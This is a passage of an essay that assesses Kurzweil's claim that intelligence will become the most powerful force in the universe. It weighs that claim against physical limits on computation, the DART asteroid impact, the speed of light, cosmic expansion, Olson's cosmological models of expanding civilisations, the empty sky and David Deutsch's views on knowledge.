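The last figure, 10⁹⁰, is probably a slip. To get 10⁸⁰ for the solar system, Kurzweil multiplied 10⁵⁰ by its mass, about 2 × 10³⁰ kg. The 10⁸⁰ particles he counts in the universe have a mass of about 10⁵³ kg, so the same method gives 10¹⁰³. In his 2002 talk, 10⁹⁰ was the number of bits the universe could hold, which he may have carried over. This doesn't damage his argument, since by his own reasoning it understates the universe's capacity.

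The limit for one kilogram is a more serious concern. Physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives limits of this kind from the speed of light, quantum mechanics and gravity, but Lloyd warned that there was no guarantee anyone would ever reach them. A computer at the 10⁵⁰ limit would be hotter than the centre of the Sun. Kurzweil also gives a more cautious figure of 10⁶⁹, which assumes that engineers use one twentieth of 1% of the solar system's matter and keep it cold. This is still 10⁴³ times the capacity of all human brains.

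The number of calculations a system could perform limits its intelligence but shows very little about how close it will get to that limit. Kurzweil points out that the particles in a rock interact constantly, but almost none of this activity does any useful computing.

### Using the laws of physics

Kurzweil wrote that intelligent matter would still follow the laws of nature, although his phrase "more powerful than physics" sounds as if minds could break them. He corrected the phrase almost immediately, writing that he should perhaps have said "more powerful than cosmology".

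The laws of physics determine what follows from a given arrangement of matter. People can't change the laws, but they can change the arrangement. Gravity pulls an aeroplane down as hard as it pulls a stone of the same weight. The aeroplane stays up because its wings push air downwards and the air pushes back. An engineer who understands both forces can get a result that would almost never happen by itself.

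Intelligence and gravity aren't really opponents, because brains and computers are physical too. The useful comparison is therefore between what matter does when something intelligent has arranged it and what it would have done otherwise. This also limits Kurzweil's claim. No arrangement of matter will produce a perpetual motion machine, although in 2002 he spoke of manipulating the laws of physics to create "any outcome" a civilisation decides on.

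### What "most powerful" could mean

If power has its physics meaning of energy per second, intelligence is far from the most powerful phenomenon in the universe. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so it releases as much energy in one second as humanity uses in about 600,000 years. A single mature hurricane releases heat about 30 times as fast as humanity uses energy, and nobody knows how to stop one.

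Power can also mean the ability to choose among many different outcomes. A person with a few kilowatts can choose to heat a house, pump water or send a message to another continent, while the Sun has no control over its output. Intelligence also produces conditions that seem to occur nowhere else. In 2003, physicists at MIT cooled a gas of sodium atoms to about half a billionth of a degree above absolute zero. The coldest natural place astronomers have found, the Boomerang Nebula, is about 1 degree above absolute zero. Kurzweil's claim is strongest in this sense of power, though part of it follows from defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

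Power can also mean how much difference something makes to the distant future. Humans have made very little difference so far. Their radio signals have travelled about a hundred light years, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years across, and have had no known effect on anything they passed. Kurzweil's forecast is mainly about power in this sense, but most of his evidence is about choosing outcomes. That evidence supports the forecast only if intelligence can use small amounts of matter and energy to control large ones.

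### The asteroid

Kurzweil's best example of intelligence controlling physical forces is destroying an incoming asteroid. Large asteroids have struck Earth every few tens of millions of years and changed the course of evolution. In 2002 Kurzweil said that this wouldn't happen again, because by the time the next one came, people would detect it, send up a probe and "blast it out of the sky". He admitted that people weren't quite ready to do this yet.

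NASA tested a gentler version of the idea twenty years later. On 26 September 2022, its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither was a threat to Earth. The spacecraft had a mass of about 580 kg and was travelling at 6.1 km per second. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success.

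The energy of the impact was about 11 billion joules, roughly the same as from burning 320 litres of petrol. The impact was effective because engineers had aimed the spacecraft so well. Dimorphos was 11 million km from Earth, and an object sent that distance in a random direction would have about one chance in 10¹⁷ of hitting it, which is about 56 bits of optimisation power on Yudkowsky's scale. This figure is rough because it ignores the movement of both bodies. A program on board steered the spacecraft for the last four hours.

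The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, and most of that change came from debris flying off the surface, which pushed the asteroid the other way. If an asteroid on course for Earth got a push of that size, it would take roughly 25 years to shift its position by one Earth radius. With 25 years' warning, engineers could therefore use a modest spacecraft to prevent a collision, but with only one year's warning they would need a much larger push. Using early knowledge of a danger to reduce the energy needed to avoid it is the kind of control Kurzweil has in mind.

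DART doesn't fully confirm his prediction. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km across, with about 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, so the same spacecraft would have had almost no effect on its path. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size and none is due to hit Earth in the next century, so there should be time to prepare. Comets are harder to prepare for, because a large one can arrive from the outer solar system with only a year or two of warning.

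### Whether the growth can continue

Controlling stars would take far more than moving one small asteroid, and Kurzweil relies on exponential growth to make up the difference. In a set of questions and answers about his 2005 book, he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, but his later figures show slower growth. In his 2024 book, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one about every 16 months. Doubling every year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 260,000.

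Very few other industries have come close to growing by a factor of 11,200. But Kurzweil had also argued that the growth rate was increasing. In 2002 he put the doubling time at less than a year, so by his own numbers, growth in computing power per dollar has since slowed.

He also expected machines to pass the total computing power of human brains in the 2020s. The 2024 book mentions a Google cloud system that could do about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023. It would take nearly four million such systems to reach the human total of 10²⁶. But AI systems already outperform people at many kinds of mental work with far less computing power than that, so passing this total may matter less than Kurzweil thought.

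*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes Kurzweil for picking examples that suited him. Commenters on the review listed technologies that had slowed or stalled, including drug discovery, nuclear power and transport. One noted that the speed record for a crewed aircraft dated from 1976. Another replied that many technologies improve by a fairly steady percentage for long periods, though the percentage sometimes changes.

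Kurzweil answers that exponential growth in computing has outlasted each technology behind it. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they turned to transistors, and then to integrated circuits. He expects three-dimensional chips to come next. This is a reasonable answer for the next few decades. But Moore's law (the regular doubling of what computers can do) is, as Lloyd put it, a law "of human ingenuity, not of nature", and a handful of past successes can't show that there will always be another technology to turn to.

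But the argument doesn't require growth to go on forever, or even to stay on Kurzweil's schedule. In 2002 he thought machines had about a millionth of the capacity of human brains, which would put the machines at 10²⁰ calculations per second. Going from 10²⁰ to 10⁸⁰ takes about 200 doublings. At one doubling every sixteen months, that would take until the 2260s instead of the early 2100s. A delay of 150 years hardly matters on a cosmic timescale. It would matter much more if growth stopped before anyone could build machines that copy themselves in space.

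### The speed of light

Exponential growth has to end once a civilisation runs short of matter nearby, because it can only get more by travelling. Suppose its frontier moves at the speed of light and has reached 100 light years from home. To double the volume it occupies, it has to reach 126 light years, which takes 26 years. From 1,000 light years, the next doubling takes 260 years. Each doubling of the civilisation's computing power, which once took a year or two, would therefore take longer than the last.

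Kurzweil acknowledged in 2002 that the spread of intelligence will be "slow" if nothing can travel faster than light. He also conjectured that intelligence could fill the whole universe within 300 years, but only if there are shortcuts such as wormholes, which are tunnels connecting distant places. He describes proposals by the physicist Kip Thorne and others for making them. Einstein's theory of gravity allows wormholes, but holding one open long enough to travel through seems to require a form of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in anything close to the necessary amount.

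Kurzweil replies that if there is a way round the speed of light, a vastly more intelligent civilisation will find it. That is probably true, but it gives no reason to think there is one, since no amount of intelligence can make the physically impossible possible.

### The expansion of the universe

Most of the universe is probably out of reach even at the speed of light. In 1998 two groups of astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. *Limits and epistemological barriers to the human knowledge of the natural world* (2023) explains that this acceleration gradually carries galaxies beyond the region we can observe.

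*The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how the expansion of space limits travel. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction. But a spacecraft leaving today at almost the speed of light could never reach anything now more than about 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between would grow too quickly. The reachable region has less than 5% of the volume of the observable universe, and it shrinks by about one part in five billion every year as galaxies near its edge become unreachable.

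Communication is even more limited than travel. A traveller who goes to a galaxy 12 billion light years away can never get a message home, because it would have to cross too much expanding space. Messages can return only from galaxies within about half the maximum reachable distance, or 8.25 billion light years, which is only an eighth of the reachable volume. Olson (2022) examined limits of this kind in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*.

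This is a big problem for Kurzweil's last step, in which he imagined a civilisation throughout the universe deciding its future. If current physics is right, the civilisation could never reach more than a small part of the universe, and its distant branches couldn't all take part in the same decision. They might agree on a plan before setting out, but nobody could correct it later.

Even so, the reachable region contains billions of galaxies, and an intelligence that controlled them would be extremely powerful by any ordinary standard. Kurzweil would only have to give up the idea that it could choose the fate of the whole universe.

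### Limits on computation

The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits how much thinking anyone can do. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated how much information a civilisation could process from now on. It can collect only a finite amount of energy before everything else moves out of reach. Erasing each bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which falls with temperature, but the acceleration keeps the temperature of space from falling to absolute zero. Dividing the energy the civilisation can collect by the minimum needed per bit gives a maximum of about 10¹²⁰ bits.

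If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles 400 times in 600 years, which multiplies it by about 10¹²⁰. Krauss and Starkman therefore concluded that no civilisation could keep up Moore's law for more than 600 years. Their conclusion rules out endless exponential growth, but it is consistent with Kurzweil's view, since he expects growth to run into the limits of the solar system's matter long before then. Asked about such limits, Kurzweil replied that "they're not very limiting", which is right for the next few centuries.

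Physical limits matter more in the long run. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that life could continue forever on a finite store of energy by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled and hibernating for long periods. Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that this wouldn't work, and that eternal life is implausible in any universe. They added that life might escape these limits if gravity allowed information to cross boundaries that otherwise separate regions of the universe.

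According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his main argument still held for analog computers, which work with continuously varying quantities instead of separate digits. Another possibility is reversible computing, in which a machine never erases anything and so avoids the minimum energy that erasing requires. But a machine with finite memory will eventually have to erase something to make room. The dispute is about whether intelligence can last forever, and intelligence could have an enormous effect on the universe even if it can't.

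### Civilisations in the equations of cosmology

Kurzweil complained that cosmologists leave intelligence out of their models. The physicist S. Jay Olson has since put it in. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treated the spread of life like a change of phase, such as water turning to steam. Bubbles appear at scattered points, each grows in all directions, and eventually they fill the space. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) gives his equation for the share of space that is still empty at time t:

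g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′]

Here f(t′) is the rate per unit volume at which expanding civilisations appear at an earlier time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one of them has filled by time t. The integral adds up the product of the two over all starting times, which gives the average number of civilisations that would have reached any given point if they could overlap.

Suppose civilisations appear at a constant rate and, for simplicity, that space isn't expanding. The integral then grows with the fourth power of time, because there are more civilisations and each has spread further. If it equals 0.1 at some moment, 90% of space is empty. When twice as much time has passed, it equals 1.6, and only 20% is empty. The universe could therefore go from almost empty to mostly full in a fairly short part of its history.

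The 2026 paper adapts this model to separate galaxies, each of which can be reached from outside or produce its own expanding civilisation. Olson's version can also include the resources civilisations use up and the competition between them.

Olson found that such civilisations could affect the expansion of the universe. If they turned a large share of matter into radiation, for example by using it as fuel, the energy in space would thin out faster, because radiation loses energy as space stretches, as well as spreading out. This supports Kurzweil's complaint, because a cosmologist who ignored life could get the future expansion slightly wrong. But ordinary matter makes up only about 5% of the energy in the universe, and dark energy, which accelerates the expansion, makes up nearly 70%, so burning all the matter within reach wouldn't stop the acceleration.

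The equation also can't show that any of this will happen. Nobody knows the value of f, which might be so low that no other expanding civilisation is within reach. It might even be zero, if interstellar travel is too difficult.

### Why the sky looks empty

If intelligence tends to take over its surroundings, one might expect to see places where it already has, but astronomers haven't found any. Kurzweil takes this as evidence that we are alone. In his view, a civilisation takes only a few centuries to get from its first computers to spreading through space. If there were millions of others, many would be millions of years ahead of us, and we would have noticed at least some of them. He concludes that humanity is probably "in the lead".

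Kurzweil doubts that other civilisations are all hiding. Some might be, but he finds it hard to believe that every one of millions would make the same choice. Intelligence doesn't guarantee a wish to expand, any more than it guarantees any other goal, so many civilisations might prefer to stay at home. The same reasoning helps him here, since it would take only one expanding civilisation to produce signs we could see.

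However, the silence might mean either that nobody else exists or that spreading between the stars is practically impossible. Suppose we start with even odds that spreading is feasible and, independently, even odds that others exist. Of the four equally likely combinations, the silence rules out the one in which others exist and spreading is feasible. Spreading is feasible in only one of the remaining three, so its probability falls from a half to a third. The silence is therefore some evidence against Kurzweil's sixth step, even though he uses it to support his view that we are first.

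The absence of visible civilisations is weaker evidence against Kurzweil's argument if fast-moving civilisations are hard to see. Suppose one started a billion light years away and spread towards us at 99% of the speed of light. The light from its beginnings would take a billion years to reach us, and its frontier would arrive only about 10 million years later, so we would see nothing unusual for most of the time it was spreading. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2015) found that its models were consistent both with civilisations that exist but can't be observed and with there being none.

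Kurzweil also answers the objection that it would be an amazing coincidence for us to be the first civilisation. He says that whichever civilisation came first would be bound to find itself in the lead and wonder at it. That explains why being first shouldn't surprise us too much, but it doesn't make us any more likely to fill the galaxy.

### Deutsch and the power of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He considered the standard prediction that the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years. This prediction assumes that nobody interferes. If our descendants are still here, they will have a strong reason to intervene, and they might learn how to remove matter from the Sun. An astrophysicist who predicts the Sun's future is therefore also implicitly predicting something about the future of knowledge.

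Deutsch developed the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. If something were impossible no matter how much people knew, he argues, a law would have to explain why. He mainly means explanatory knowledge, which covers why things happen as well as what happens. Someone who understands why stars shine can work out what would happen in a star nobody has seen.

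Deutsch's argument differs from Kurzweil's in two ways. Kurzweil measures progress in calculations per second, but a computer can perform vast numbers of calculations and discover nothing. Kurzweil also thinks he can predict roughly when progress will occur. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, thinks nobody can predict the growth of knowledge far ahead, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. He thinks people could save the Sun, but that they might never find out how, or might wipe themselves out first.

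Deutsch's version is more careful, but "achievable with the right knowledge" is a broad phrase. An astronomer who knows exactly how to deflect a comet still can't do it if she has no rocket and the comet will hit in an hour. Deutsch could answer that the laws of physics forbid building a rocket and reaching the comet in an hour, so the case fits his rule. But then his rule only describes what people could do with enough time and materials, and it doesn't show that they will have either.

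He may also give explanation too much credit. The Yandruwandha could live on nardoo without knowing about the enzyme in it, so people can gain a good deal of power from knowledge that explains very little. DART supports his view better. Nobody had deflected an asteroid before, and engineers could aim the spacecraft only because they understood how gravity and momentum work everywhere.

### Evolution and gravity as rivals

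Evolution is arguably more powerful than intelligence, since it produced intelligence. It has also been changing Earth for much longer. Oxygen-releasing bacteria began to transform the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and almost every large animal now depends on oxygen.

But a cause isn't always more powerful than its effect. A match can start a forest fire without being more powerful than the fire. Natural selection also can't prepare for something that hasn't happened yet, while intelligence is much faster and can plan for events that no ancestor survived. Dinosaurs lived for more than 160 million years without evolving any defence against asteroids, but people had a defence that worked on a small asteroid 65 years after launching their first satellite.

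The atmosphere also shows that intelligent beings can change a planet without meaning to. People have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since the 18th century, which is extremely fast by geological standards, but hardly anyone was trying to do so. McCarthy's definition is about the ability to achieve goals, and the rise in carbon dioxide isn't evidence that people can make the planet what they want it to be.

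Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of evolution, so he doesn't really treat evolution as a rival to intelligence. If that is right, one could just as well call evolution the most powerful phenomenon and intelligence its latest method. The choice depends partly on where one draws the line between the two.

Gravity has a stronger claim to being the most powerful phenomenon, but that claim rests on life's dependence on gravity, which is too weak a test of power. Gravity gathered the gas that became the stars and the dust that became Earth. By the same test, electromagnetism would be equally powerful, because there would be no atoms without it, and so would everything else that life depends on.

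A better test is to keep the laws of nature fixed and ask which of the things that can vary makes the most difference. Gravity works the same way whatever anyone does, while a planet might or might not have intelligent life on it. So far, intelligence has made no difference to nearly all of the universe, but it has made a large difference on Earth and has changed Dimorphos's orbital period by 33 minutes.

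### Power now and power later

Most of Kurzweil's evidence is about what intelligence will become, so it doesn't show that intelligence is the most powerful phenomenon in the universe now. Kurzweil could reply that intelligence is already powerful in the way a stick of dynamite is before anyone lights it. But dynamite needs only a spark. For intelligence to control a galaxy, people or their machines would first have to invent most of the technology, survive long enough to use it and keep wanting to.

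Kurzweil has changed very little of this. In his 2024 book, he again divides the history of the universe into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry. He places humanity in the fourth, in which people build technology that stores and processes information. In the fifth, people merge with that technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", which is matter organised to compute as densely as possible. He stresses that exponential growth doesn't imply infinity, and he writes that humanity may not survive if it fails to deal with the dangers along the way.

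Kurzweil was still talking about expansion in November 2026, when he told Fortune in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". He described AI as something people had made to extend their own thinking, not something separate that had come "from Mars". This is why he has always described the intelligence he expects to fill the universe as human, even though he thinks hardly any of it will be biological. Someone who doubts that future machines will share human goals could accept every number in his argument and still deny that the power would belong to humans.
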